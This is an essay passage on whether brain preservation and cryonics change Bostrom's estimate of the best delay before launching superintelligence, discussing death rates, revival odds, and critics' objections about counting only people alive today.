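Preservation matters less when safety research is slow. One LessWrong commenter asked why Bostrom never mentioned brain preservation, and thought it absurd to recommend an immediate launch at a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year if a superintelligence could probably recover preserved minds. Bostrom's reply addressed a different point, about the 1,400 years. With the extra term for preservation, an immediate launch remains the best choice until the chance of revival reaches about 47%. Above that, the best choice is to wait for centuries, so storage would have to last that long.

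Bostrom's formula also overestimates how many people die during a short delay. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that 2.5% of people die every year. The actual rate is roughly 0.8%, since 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year. Most people alive today will die several decades from now, not at a steady rate starting this year. With a 0.8% death rate and a starting risk of 20%, the best delay rises from eight months to about eleven years, or slightly less if the formula allowed for people ageing during the delay. A 25% chance of revival adds about three years, much as before. Correcting the death rate therefore lengthens the best delay more than preservation does.

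Bostrom comes closest to modelling preservation when he tests what happens if ordinary deaths nearly stop before the launch. He assumes that the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as developers have a system capable of AGI. This version also discounts later years and assumes that safety research moves fastest just after such a system exists, when researchers can study it directly. The best pause gets longer, "but not dramatically so". With a lower discount rate, it would be much longer in the cases where the risk stays high. Preservation would lengthen the pause less, since the people it helps still die and only some of them come back.

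### Preservation as an alternative to racing

Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, the neuroscientist who led the surveys of doctors and neuroscientists, makes the same case without equations in "Brain Preservation as Existential Risk Reduction", a 2026 essay in *Preserving Hope*, the Brain Preservation Foundation's newsletter. He argues that large gambles look reasonable only because the alternative is certain death. Someone who was sure of being around in fifty years, whatever happened with AI, would have much less reason to accept a dangerous launch. He proposes brain preservation as a hedge for people who would otherwise die in the next few years, and thinks a tiny fraction of the money going into AI companies could do a lot for it.

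He also argues that it is inconsistent to expect superintelligence to give us almost unlimited power over biology while assuming that a well-preserved brain is beyond saving. In his view, uploading someone from such a brain looks considerably easier than reversing ageing in a living body. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks AGI will end ageing within ten years but gives cryonics almost no chance.

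The Cryonics Society calls the essay unusually original but describes it as speculative commentary, not a research result. Zeleznikow-Johnston writes for an organisation that promotes preservation, so he has a stake in the conclusion. He says Bostrom left preservation out by labelling it arcane, but Bostrom's list of arcane topics doesn't include preservation. The list does include digital minds, which would cover some forms of revival.

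Bostrom partly agrees. He wrote on LessWrong that progress in cryonics would be a good way to lengthen the AGI timeline that is best for people alive today, and that progress in longevity medicine would be better still. He thinks there is "at least a somewhat decent chance" that preservation has already been good enough for decades. But hardly anybody signs up, and he considers the social obstacles formidable, partly because people don't want to be cut off from the life they know. More people would accept a medicine that kept them alive.

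Low membership matters because his model averages over everyone. If 1% of the world's people had cryopreservation cover that gave them a 25% chance of revival, and the risk started at 50%, the best delay for the whole population would be about nine days longer. Actual membership is a few thousand, far below 1%.

Zeleznikow-Johnston argues that more research could show whether preservation works, and that more money could make it cheap and widely available. If AGI arrives soon, there is little time for either. At the $45,000 that Sparks charges to preserve a brain, preserving everyone who dies in a year would cost about $2.8 trillion, more than 2% of the world's economic output. The price would presumably fall a lot at that scale, but somebody would still have to train teams and build storage. If AGI is three years away, preservation can't change the fate of most people who die before it arrives.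 It could do much more during a long pause in AI development, though governments would have to agree to the pause before the preservation system existed.

Even a cheap and proven preservation method might not slow the AI companies down. Zeleznikow-Johnston doubts that fear of death drives them, because the leaders of the main laboratories are middle-aged and have decades of ordinary life ahead. He considers money and power more plausible motives. But he argues that saving lives can still matter as a justification, because "we can't slow down, people are dying" sounds much better in public than a wish to control a powerful technology. Preservation would make that justification less convincing. Sam Altman was on Nectome's waiting list in 2018, and OpenAI has kept racing, which is weak evidence that personal access to preservation does not make a leader cautious.

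Others think that the desire behind cryonics could make the race worse. In *Cryonics support is a cached thought?*, one participant suggested that signing up has symbolic value because researchers might be less willing to gamble with life if people were more committed to it. The reply quoted two people arguing with Yudkowsky on Twitter. One badly wanted to live forever and saw AGI as the best chance, although a small one. The other said that anyone who needlessly delays AI has blood on their hands. Cryonics can express both sentiments, and both are compatible with racing to build AGI.

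The participants are describing different effects. Telling people that death is a tragedy might make them want AGI sooner, while offering them a credible way to survive a delay gives them a reason to wait. Cryonics campaigns usually do both. Which effect is stronger depends on how much confidence people have in revival, and most people have very little.

Some of Bostrom's critics also doubted that society could keep preserved people safe during a long delay. One LessWrong commenter opposed rushing because of the suffering it might cause, but found cryonics an unconvincing alternative. The commenter argued that other dangerous technologies would keep advancing even if AI were paused, and doubted that civilisation was run well enough to avoid a catastrophe for many decades. Bostrom also worries about nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He thinks people would favour a much slower pace if they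 could be made safe both individually and collectively, but preservation offers only some individual safety.

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause on AI could push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, require oppressive enforcement, or become a permanent ban. Paying for preservation has none of these effects, but it doesn't stop anyone from building AI either. If a pause did become permanent, people in storage could not campaign to end it, and those who needed a superintelligence to revive them would never wake.

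### Who counts?

Preservation matters in this debate mainly to people who accept Bostrom's decision to count only those alive today, which many of his critics don't. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for speed and then say he doesn't endorse it. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for studying the narrower question first and leaving future generations for a later paper, which might come too late.

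Häggström also objects that the model ignores what living people want. He expects that an ordinary person would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Häggström fears that policymakers, or Dario Amodei of Anthropic, will take the paper literally.

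Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection on LessWrong. He argued that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand, and that the model's count of healthy years leaves most of this out. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views and is worth working out separately. He agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but added that concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one.

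Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was harsher, comparing the premise to advising somebody who wants to avoid death and doesn't care how many others they kill. He said any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they were serving their present citizens than as if they valued all possible future people equally. He added that his earlier papers had explored the opposite assumption, and that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a view they may not hold. Habryka accepted that most people care less about future generations than about their own, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

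Bostrom's answer is reasonable for a philosophy paper, but his conclusion depends heavily on its premise. One reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the launch moves from eight months away to eleven years away, and these people's life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to about 1,008. The rerun produced a delay of at least four years in every case Bostrom had considered.

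A modest concern for future people therefore lengthens the delay more than a 40% chance of revival does. Somebody with this concern has a strong reason to go slowly even without cryonics. But if preservation gave them a 25% chance of revival, the same 10% sacrifice would allow a delay of nearly 17 years instead of 11.
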